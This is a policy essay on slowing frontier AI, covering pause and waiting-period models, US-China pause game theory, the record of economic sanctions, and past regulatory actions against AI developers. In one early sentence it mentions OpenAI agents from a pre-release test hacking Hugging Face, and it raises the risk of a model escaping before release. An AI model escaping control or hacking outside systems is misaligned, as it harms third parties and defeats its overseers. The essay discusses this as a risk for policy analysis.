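The other restriction lets developers keep building but makes them wait longer before releasing each new model. If drafting is worth about six months, and American companies wait an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the best models on each side might then hardly change, and could even widen. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says distillation mainly helps Chinese developers refine existing models between major releases, while the large training runs behind those releases depend on computing power. Holding models back might therefore slow Chinese updates but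 do little to slow the next generation.

Delaying releases preserves the lead so well because it does not slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies. It protects the public from criminals who would misuse a new model, but not from a model that escapes before release. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face came from a pre-release test. Limiting inputs gives up more of the lead but does more to reduce the danger that a pause is meant to prevent.

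Even a good estimate of the lead may not settle the political argument. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Officials who always want a larger lead will never be willing to give up any of it by slowing down.

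### Six weeks' delay for two or three days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

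In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Anthropic's six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or at most about 7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect was small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Amodei accepts that this smaller-scale work will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

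Amodei has also proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much both waits would delay superintelligence. The other estimates in the table are the group's own.

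| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days with every new model | About 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research, 37 days for superintelligence |
| Waiting 60 days with every new model | 126 days for superintelligence |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days with every new model | About 2 months for AI that fully automates AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |

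A waiting period delays progress more because it applies to every new model. The delay is still much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

It is unclear how much the six weeks cost Anthropic. The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company's share prospectus had already mentioned the delay among its risk factors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. But the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, on a day when index funds had to buy them anyway. Nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one.

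Anthropic chose to accept this disruption, and may gain more than two or three days from it, since its new model may be safer and harder to steal. A government that ordered every developer to postpone a training run could not assume that they would all use the time equally well. If they just waited and carried on with their other research, the public would gain a few days from six weeks of disruption.

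If a rival is racing, a waiting period can raise the global chance of a catastrophe even though it lowers the leader's own chance of causing one. Gan finds this for a rule that makes researchers use models from some months earlier, which is close to what Amodei proposes. Most of the slowing comes late, when the follower can catch up while both countries have very dangerous systems. Fixing the share of computing power that goes to research spreads the delay more evenly. Lifland also prefers limits on computing power for AI research to Amodei's idea of blocking models that lack adequate safeguards. This is not independent support, because Gan's figures rest partly on the AI Futures Project's assumptions.

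### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but each may fear that the other is secretly continuing. Gan finds that this danger grows with time, because the gap between the two countries' models stays the same while both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 therefore has far more computing power than one that starts on the first day, and it catches up with the paused leader in less than half the time.

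Inspectors don't need to be very good at first. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating undetected. A country that gets caught goes back to the open race and its payoff of 1. If q is the chance of being caught in time, cheating stops being attractive when

1 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q) ≤ 2.5,

or when q is at least 32%. But as the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time in which to catch it, so the countries have to spend more on inspections to keep q at 32%.

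| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Payoff from the pause after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the pause is worth less to each country than the payoff of 1 it would get from racing, so both would rather give up the pause than pay for enough inspections. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating would have been adequate at the start, but by then it is much too slow.

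The date when the pause stops being worthwhile depends heavily on the assumptions. If inspections cost half as much, the pause would remain worthwhile until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, the countries would never begin it. If computing power doubled every three months, the limit would be month 10.9, so an agreement that also restricted new chips and data centres should last longer. Committing both countries to the same safety research should also prolong the pause, and in one version it extends the limit to month 25.5. All of these pauses are far shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", under which the United States and China would stop in 2035 and restart in 2040.

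A country might also leave an agreement openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Notice gives the other countries time to respond, but a country that intends to cheat has no reason to give it.

### Threatening trade to get a deal

These models assume that the two countries can agree to pause together. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Days earlier, Campbell had written in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (2026) that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that Xi and Trump might cooperate on AI's most dangerous risks.

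Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten limits on trade to obtain a mutual deal. Gan's model supports the point about second place. If the leader would win 60% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat. A joint pause then stops being worthwhile in month 2.9 instead of month 18.9.

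In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a threat could help. If C is 3 and the clear leader from the earlier table pauses, its rival gets 0.119 by pausing too and 0.151 by racing. A trade penalty that reduced the rival's payoff from racing by just over 0.03, or about 3% of what it would gain from winning, would make it prefer to pause. If C is 1.5, the penalty has to be almost four times as large.

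A threat that works does little harm, because nobody has to carry it out. If it fails, the government must either lose credibility or impose the trade limits, which would need the same justification as other sanctions. The rival may also retaliate with its own trade limits.

Lifland would have the United States begin with a pause instead of a threat. It would stop development as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate. It would let development resume, as slowly as it safely can, only if China seems determined to race whatever happens. The plan resembles Irving's trial pause, but for a whole country.

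### How dangerous the rival is

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same 15% risk when they race, so a lone pause cannot increase the danger in their model. Many opponents of a pause, however, think Chinese developers are more dangerous than American ones. Suppose instead that the rival's risk when racing is r, while the other state's remains 15%. If two equal states both race, each wins half the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × r. If the other state pauses, the rival wins 82% of the time, and the chance is 0.82 × r. The pause increases the danger if r is above about 24%. If the pausing state is a clear leader, its rival wins only 38% of the time, and the pause increases the danger only if r is above about 51%.

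Whether a pause helps or harms can therefore depend on the size of the lead and the rival's carelessness. Officials can investigate both by comparing models and studying how foreign developers test theirs, though the estimates will still be rough. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* mentions a September estimate that put models with freely downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, only three to six months behind the best, and says the gap might grow to nine months.

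None of these models gives a reliable chance of success to use in the break-even formula. Gan says no evidence shows how much the two countries value survival and control, and describes the numbers as a scenario. When Gan replaces the example's milder risks with the scenario's own, a joint pause is worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so deadly that the leader would not restart even if it caught its rival cheating, so the rival has no reason to fear being caught. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the pause stops being worthwhile almost at once, because there is less danger to avoid. The models also leave out lawsuits, elections and lobbying, any of which could end a pause long before a rival caught up.

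## How often sanctions between states have worked

Officials who distrust probabilities taken from a model might look at past attempts by governments to coerce one another, of which economic sanctions have the longest record. *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (Yalcin, Felbermayr et al., 2025) lists 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. Published success rates range from under 5% to more than half, largely because researchers count different things.

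### From 34% to 5% with the same cases

Until the mid-1980s, most scholars thought sanctions were much less effective than military force. Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, assisted by Kimberly Ann Elliott, changed many minds with *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. The second edition, published in 1990, counts 40 successes in 115 episodes since 1914, a rate usually given as 34%. The third edition uses 174 case studies.

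Hufbauer and his co-authors gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government, or "sender", got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. An episode could therefore qualify even if the sender got only part of what it wanted and the sanctions were only one of the causes.

In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* summarises his recount. In 18 cases Pape thought that direct or indirect force had settled the dispute. In eight the target never made the concession. Six were trade disputes, which he did not regard as sanctions for political purposes, and three were too unclear to judge. Five successes in 115 is just over 4%, and Pape considered three of the five trivial. In one of these,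 Canada gave up a plan to move its embassy in Israel from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem. The most substantial success was India's pressure on Nepal, which had bought anti-aircraft guns from China.

More than half of the drop comes from the 18 cases that involved force. If those cases still count as successes and Pape's other corrections stand, 23 of the 115 episodes succeeded, or 20%. Pape has good reason to exclude them if the question is whether sanctions can replace war. But a government may want to know whether sanctions improve its chances when it is also using other means, and for that purpose counting every such case as a failure is too harsh. Elliott and Pape continued the dispute in the same journal, where Pape's reply was titled *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

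### Counting threats, and asking the sender

Both counts leave out most cases in which a government threatened sanctions and never had to impose them. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a dataset built to include these. A case begins when a government threatens or imposes sanctions and demands a change in the target's behaviour. Of the 1,412 cases, 845 led to sanctions and 567 ended as threats. Ordinary trade disputes, which Pape would have excluded, make up 48% of the cases.

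Morgan and colleagues count each target as a separate case, so the sanctions that the United States and Canada imposed on India and Pakistan over nuclear proliferation make two cases. They record whether the target gave way completely or partly, whether the two sides negotiated a settlement, whether the sender backed down, and whether the outcome came before or after sanctions began. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) report in *Economic Sanctions* that targets changed their policies in over half of all cases in an earlier version of the dataset, including cases where sanctions were only threatened. They put the rate at around a quarter for sanctions that governments imposed. They cite the 1990 edition of Hufbauer's study for the same figure, although that edition's own count is higher.

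The Global Sanctions Data Base covers more years but leaves out threats. It defines a case as a political decision by a country, a group of countries or an international organisation to restrict economic activity with one or more others. The compilers sort outcomes into total success, partial success, negotiated settlement, failure and still in place, relying on public documents and announcements from those imposing the sanctions. A government that wants to end a sanction has a reason to announce that it worked. Felbermayr and colleagues themselves advise caution about declarations that end sanctions after many years, because the policymakers' aims may have changed.

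The success rate also depends on how unfinished cases are counted. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, used the database to examine 858 sanctions meant to defend human rights, promote democracy or destabilise a regime. The senders judged 436 successful and 113 failed, while 309 were still in place. That is a success rate of 51% across all cases, or 79% among those that had ended. The second figure overstates how often sanctions work, because those that achieve nothing can stay in place for decades. The American embargo on Cuba, which began in 1962, still counts as ongoing rather than failed.

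| Count | Cases | Who or what decides success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott | 115 episodes, 1914–1990 | Researchers' scores for the result and for the sanctions' contribution | 34% |
| Pape's recount | The same 115 | A political concession that force does not explain | Under 5% |
| Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions | Threats and impositions, one target each | Researchers' record of whether the target changed its policy | Over half with threats, about a quarter without |
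| Global Sanctions Data Base, cases on rights, democracy or regime change | 858 impositions, 1950–2023 | The sender's own statements | 51% of all cases, 79% of finished ones |

None of these figures is the single correct one. Pape's is the most useful to someone choosing between sanctions and war, and the last row is the least useful to anyone who doubts what governments say about their own policies.

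### Why imposed sanctions are the hard cases

A government that knows it would give in once sanctions began to hurt does better to give in before they are imposed and avoid the damage. The governments that end up under sanctions are therefore mostly the ones that were never going to yield, which explains the gap between a quarter and over half.

Suppose a state threatens 100 governments with sanctions over something they are all doing. Thirty give way at the threat. The state imposes sanctions on the other 70, and ten of them, which had waited in case it was bluffing, then give way. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 10 in 70, or 14%, but the policy of threatening sanctions and carrying them out has changed the behaviour of 40 governments in 100.

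The difference also affects the moral calculation. If each imposed sanction does one unit of harm, a researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions counts 70 units of harm for ten successes, or seven units per success. Including the governments that yielded to the threat lowers this to 1.75 units. If the sender concluded from the 14% that sanctions were futile and stopped imposing them, governments would soon stop fearing its threats, and it would lose the 30 early successes too.

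Datasets also miss some successes. Felbermayr and colleagues point out that a government considering a nuclear test already expects sanctions, and may decide against the test before anyone threatens them. Morgan and colleagues left standing threats of this kind out of their data, because counting them would let the United States claim a success for every country that does not sponsor terrorism.

That decision shows how the argument can overstate the effect of threats. Some of the 30 governments might have changed course anyway. If ten would have, the policy achieved 30 changes in 100, not 40. A sender may also threaten mainly the governments it expects to yield, which would make threats look more effective than they are. Because of selection, a low success rate among imposed sanctions understates what a credible policy achieves, but it is uncertain by how much.

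It also leaves a moral problem. In the example, people in 60 countries suffer sanctions that will not change what their governments do, partly so that 30 other governments will believe the next threat. McInerney defends lost wars in the same way, justifying the fight against one aggressor by its effect on others. This may be acceptable if the harm falls on the leaders who refused to yield, but if it falls on patients and children, the sender is making them suffer to convince other governments that its threats are serious.

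### Aims, time and other countries

Success rates vary widely with the aim of the sanctions. In the Global Sanctions Data Base, sanctions meant to prevent a war succeed more often than those meant to end one, and those meant to destabilise a regime usually fail. Felbermayr and colleagues conclude that sanctions work better when less is at stake for the target. A ruler may release some prisoners to recover lost trade, but he is unlikely to give up power for it.

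Sabatini and Isard found that sanctions meant to promote rights and democracy succeeded more often against democratic or partly democratic governments than against autocracies such as China, Belarus and Cuba. They call the result preliminary. Poland is among the countries with the most successes, but communist rule collapsed across Eastern Europe in 1989, and sanctions were at most one of many causes. A government that imposes sanctions to promote democracy may therefore get credit for changes that the target country's own citizens brought about.

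Sabatini and Isard also recommend that sanctions have a limited aim, announced at the start. American sanctions on Iran have had several purposes, including stopping its nuclear programme, combating terrorism and punishing human rights abuses. This made it hard for Iran's leaders to tell which concession would end the sanctions, and for American officials to say what they would accept.

Sanctions that began in the 1950s and have since ended lasted more than 13 years on average, while those from the 2010s lasted 2.7. These averages are hard to compare, because a sanction imposed in 2015 could have lasted only eight years by 2023, and those still in force are not counted. Targets adapt over time. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that trade sanctions led Iran to increase production in some branches of farming by up to 30%. A long-lasting sanction may also gain domestic supporters who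 make it hard to lift, as the embargo on Cuba has. Sabatini and Isard therefore want governments to decide in advance what they will do if a sanction has not worked by a set date.

Other countries can undo much of a sanction's effect. China and India bought 26% of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75% in early 2023, after European buyers had largely withdrawn. Felbermayr and colleagues report estimates by Yalcin and colleagues which suggest that closer trade with China, India and Turkey may have left Russia with a net gain.

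Countries that impose sanctions can recruit more countries to join them or punish outsiders who keep trading with the target. The French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion in penalties for processing transactions for countries under American sanctions. Sanctions by many countries do considerably more economic damage than sanctions by one. But more damage does not reliably produce more concessions, because a target compares the damage with what it would have to give up. Some researchers find complete trade bans more effective than partial ones, while others find narrowly targeted measures more successful than broad ones.

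The success rate of sanctions rose until 1995 and then fell, according to *The global sanctions data base*, which introduced the first version of the dataset. Felbermayr and colleagues suspect that globalisation has made bilateral sanctions easier to evade, so that threats from large countries are less effective than they used to be.

### Deaths associated with sanctions

A sender usually loses little by imposing sanctions, so Felbermayr and colleagues think that sanctions with even a 30% chance of success might be highly cost-effective. That is true only if one ignores the harm to people in the target country. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Global Health*, Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot compared death rates by age group in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. They found that unilateral sanctions (those imposed without the United Nations) were associated with about 564,000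 deaths a year.

Their study is a panel analysis, which follows many countries over many years and tests whether death rates under sanctions are higher than expected from a country's own history and the experience of other countries. Such comparisons are very difficult because governments attract sanctions by fighting wars, repressing their people or wrecking their economies, all of which also kill people. Felbermayr and colleagues complain that much of the research on sanctions ignores this problem. They add that the usual panel methods can give biased results when countries come under sanctions and later leave them.

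Several critics accept the main finding but dispute what follows from it. In *Beyond national resilience*, Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) call the evidence compelling and note that the harm from American unilateral sanctions fell on children and on people aged 60 to 80. But they point to an earlier study by Gutmann and colleagues in which UN sanctions took a greater toll than American ones. Until someone explains why the studies disagree, it would be rash to infer how deadly a sanction is from whether the UN approved it.

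A global average can be a poor guide to a particular country. Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, observes that Iran has been under some of the world's most extensive sanctions, yet its life expectancy shows no clear break when the sanctions changed. Majdzadeh does not conclude that they did no harm. Iranian studies found repeated problems with the supply and price of medicines, and families and the health system may have absorbed some of the harm before it affected death rates.

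It is also uncertain how the deaths come about. Stanford Health Policy's *Academics Can Aid Sanctions Design To Minimize Humanitarian Impact* describes a commentary, published with the mortality study, that calls for research into the mechanisms. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, a review of research on poorer countries, gives one of the clearer examples. American measures against guerrilla-controlled mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo seem to have raised infant mortality by reducing the incomes of people who depended on mining.

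Other disputes concern Venezuela, where the economy was already in serious trouble before the harshest sanctions. In a 2019 paper, Weisbrot and the economist Jeffrey Sachs attributed more than 40,000 deaths in 2017 and 2018 to sanctions. Researchers writing for Brookings judged their method unfit to estimate the effect, but this criticism does not refute the later study of 152 countries. The dispute continued in May 2026, when Rodríguez (2026), in *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse*, rejected a claim that most of the fall in income came before the sanctions and accused its proponents of disregarding oil prices.

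The annual figure is also easy to multiply carelessly. transnational.live's *What Mearsheimer Gets Right — and Wrong — About 38 Million Sanctions Deaths* (2026) strongly criticizes sanctions but warns against turning a statistical association into a total number of people the United States has killed. Even if the true annual toll were a tenth of the estimate, it would exceed 56,000 deaths, and a sender would need a very good reason to ignore it.

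### Using the record for AI developers

None of these success rates should be used in the break-even formula, because they measure how often governments give in to other governments. If a pause needed a 10% chance of success to be worth imposing, Hufbauer's 34% would justify it and Pape's 5% would rule it out. But a domestic developer will usually have to obey, and a foreign developer may give in more easily than its government would, or may have to do what its government wants.

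The datasets also measure whether sanctions changed the target's behaviour, not whether they protected anyone. Most of these researchers would record a restriction on chips as a failure if it delayed a dangerous model without extracting any concession.

The death tolls from sanctions are also hard to apply to AI restrictions. Broad sanctions can kill by cutting off medicines, imports and poor families' income, which a fine on a software company does not do. A pause in AI development could still cause deaths, but officials would have to estimate those directly instead of relying on figures from sanctions. However, banks and suppliers often refuse lawful business with a sanctioned country because they fear penalties, and cloud companies facing heavy fines might likewise turn away harmless customers.

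Evidence about the aims, duration and coordination of sanctions is more useful, because these factors matter for reasons that do not depend on the target being a state. A developer told to fix a particular security flaw knows how to end the restriction, whereas one told to become trustworthy does not. Rivals and suppliers adapt to a restriction over time, so a government should set a date for reviewing it. Russia found new buyers for its oil within about a year, and AI customers may be able to change suppliers faster.

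The selection problem applies to some restrictions on AI and not to others. If a law threatens large fines for skipping safety tests, most developers will run the tests, and the few who pay fines will be the most defiant. A regulator could then fine ten companies, change the conduct of only one, and still have a law that works well. But developers cannot avoid a forced pause on every developer above a certain size by behaving more safely, so the threat of a pause has no early successes to weigh against the pause's costs, unless the government first offers to call it off in return for safer conduct.

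<!-- Note to the editor: page S4 (the mortality study) is not used. The researcher's note says the tool barred the article and said not to seek it elsewhere. The study's figures here come from your brief and from published letters about it, so its statistical method and its results by type of sanction are told only in outline. The years of the 564,000 figure are left out because the brief and the researcher's note disagree. -->

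## What restrictions on AI developers have achieved so far

Governments have been restricting AI developers for only about four years, so there are far fewer cases to study than with sanctions between states. There are few enough to examine each one closely and ask who bore the burden of the restriction and what the developer would probably have done without it. The second question is often hard to answer because AI companies revise their products every few weeks and may have already been planning a change when a government ordered it.

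### American chips and Chinese computing power

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, and restricted sales of the equipment for making them. Officials said China was using this kind of computing power to modernise its armed forces and watch its citizens. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that people who study the controls as semiconductor policy miss their purpose, which is to limit the computing power available for advanced AI. The controls set no conditions that Chinese developers could meet to regain their supply, such as testing their models more carefully, so the measure has to work by denying them computing power.

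Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, bore much of the direct cost. It designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the American government then tightened the rules to cover them. From April 2025, Nvidia needed a licence to sell one of these chips, the H20, in China. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the following quarter, with none in China. But in the same quarter Nvidia sold about $650 million worth of H20 chips elsewhere, and its revenue from data-centre computing was $33.8 billion, 50% more than a year earlier. It had enough other customers to absorb the loss of the Chinese market. Chinese developers, and presumably many other Chinese businesses and universities, had to pay more for computing or do without.

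The controls seem to have kept computing power scarce in China, which has plenty of electricity but lacks good chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest data centres in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in the United States.

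In another analysis, Epoch AI attributes the shortage largely to a lack of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it can produce roughly 200 times as much in total. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to shrink to 11 times by 2028 and its advantage per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would leave it about 100 times ahead overall. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of memory in 2028, giving it about as much as Nvidia, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power.

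Smugglers also bring in finished chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024. The low figure would hardly matter, but the high one would have been enough to equip more than one of the largest training sites of the time. Chinese developers can also legally rent American chips in other countries. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, there are no caps on how much they can rent, even of more advanced chips, and cloud companies do not publish how much they supply. In 2026 the US government turned to curbs on overseas computing too.

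Evidence is growing that Chinese chips can replace some American ones. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and starting to train them. Tech Buzz China, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, examines whether the Chinese company Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors, as it claims. A Huawei executive has declared the American curbs largely overcome, but the company has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells replacement chips.

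Serving users demands less of chips than training does. A developer can spread users' requests over many separate machines, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips to work closely together for weeks. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips to serve users is therefore only weak evidence that it could train its best models without Nvidia. It still weakens the controls, because it frees American chips for training.

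Without the controls, Chinese developers would almost certainly have bought more American chips. Epoch AI predicts in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that they will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and full of bugs. By the Institute for Progress's figures, each doubling of computing power moves a developer ahead by a little over three months. If the controls have halved Chinese developers' computing power, the delay is about three months, or six to seven months if they have cut it to a quarter. Learning from American models would make up part of the delay.

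A delay of this size fits what has happened since. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones by the end of that year, even though the United States kept far more computing power, but on Epoch's measure they have trailed by about seven months on average. The delay has not made Chinese developers choose to stop or slow down, and it protects the public only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer. American developers have mostly used their lead to build more capable models, as the controls were meant to let them do.

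The controls may also have hastened the growth of China's chip industry, although China was expanding chip production for years before the AI boom. A more immediate threat to the policy is President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. This could undo much of what years of controls achieved. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

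### ChatGPT's month away from Italy

Unlike the chip controls, Italy's order against ChatGPT came with specific demands and took away nothing that OpenAI needed to build its models.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It said the company had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on so much of it, and did nothing to keep young children from using ChatGPT. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. Less than two weeks later, the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the ban, most of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of April.

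OpenAI met enough of the Garante's demands to return to Italy on 28 April. It explained more fully how it trained its models, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's permission. But it said it could not yet correct false statements ChatGPT made about people, as the Garante wanted, and offered to delete the information instead. A child could also get past the age check just by clicking the button.

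OpenAI might have made some of these changes anyway. Other European regulators were asking similar questions, and in the same week OpenAI gave users everywhere a way to keep their conversations out of its training data. But it probably would not have added a button for Italian users or met the Garante's timetable without the order. The order probably led OpenAI to make changes sooner and in a stronger form than it otherwise would have.

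Most of the harm fell on Italians who used ChatGPT for their work. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied programmers, whose output is unusually easy to measure because many store their code on the website GitHub. They compared how Ital、programmers' output changed when the ban began with how it changed in other European countries over the same days. In an early version of the study, they found that Italians' output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered. They also found a significant increase in the use of tools for getting round internet blocks, judging by Google searches and by traffic on Tor, a network that hides where its users are.

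Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced the first result with a more complicated one based on over 36,000 programmers. Without ChatGPT, less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. The 50% fall is therefore a poor estimate of the harm the ban did, and some users may have benefited for a while. Probably nobody would have predicted this, which is a reason to be cautious about estimating C when calculating whether a restriction is worthwhile.

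Users could get ChatGPT back by pretending to be abroad, which reduced the harm to them. Such evasion would have defeated a ban meant to keep Italians away from the product, but the Garante wanted to change how OpenAI treated their data, and OpenAI still had to satisfy the Garante to serve the rest of the country openly.

### Blocks on DeepSeek and Grok

The Garante had less success with DeepSeek. In January 2025 it asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected and where the company kept it. The two Chinese companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this reply wholly inadequate and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek seems to have thought that it had little to lose in Europe, whereas OpenAI had customers, a reputation and other regulators to worry about there.

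South Korea's privacy regulator had more success with the same company a few weeks later. In February it suspended new downloads of the DeepSeek app but let existing users keep using it. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not taken enough account of Korean law, appointed a local representative and revised its privacy policy. Downloads resumed at the end of April. The Korean approach may have worked because it was milder, but DeepSeek had also had a little more time to adjust to international attention and had seen several governments turn against it.

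Both regulators wanted to protect personal data, and blocking the app helped because it cannot send people's conversations to China if they cannot install it. But a block would offer almost no protection against a dangerous model. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, so anyone in Milan or Seoul can download and run a copy without DeepSeek's involvement. A government that feared what people could do with the model would have had to act before its release, in a country where it had no authority.

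In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women, and in some cases children, without their consent. Anyone could check whether xAI had fixed the problem by asking Grok for such a picture. Within days the company said it would stop Grok from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothes. All three governments restored access within about three weeks, after xAI gave them assurances.

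The three governments were not acting alone, so their blocks may not fully explain this apparently quick success. Regulators in Britain and California opened investigations within days of the first block, and either of those markets probably mattered more to xAI. The improvement was also incomplete, since Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce some sexualised images in early February. The blocks slightly inconvenienced people who had been using Grok for something else, most of whom could switch to another chatbot in the meantime.

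### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, while regulators in Europe and Asia were asking developers to accept more limits, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) threatened a developer for refusing to remove some limits.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under a contract that restricted how they could use it. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace these restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough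 for use in autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. The two bans were only contractual promises, as Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

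Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the government carried out the first threat. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade companies that do business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he made the designation formal under two laws.

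The measures hurt others as well as Anthropic, the company they targeted. Anthropic told the court that if they stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations said their members had lost contracts and would have to rebuild products that contained Claude. The measures also caused problems for the Pentagon. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was the only model available on the Pentagon's classified systems in February. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was still moving its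 classified work to other developers in September.

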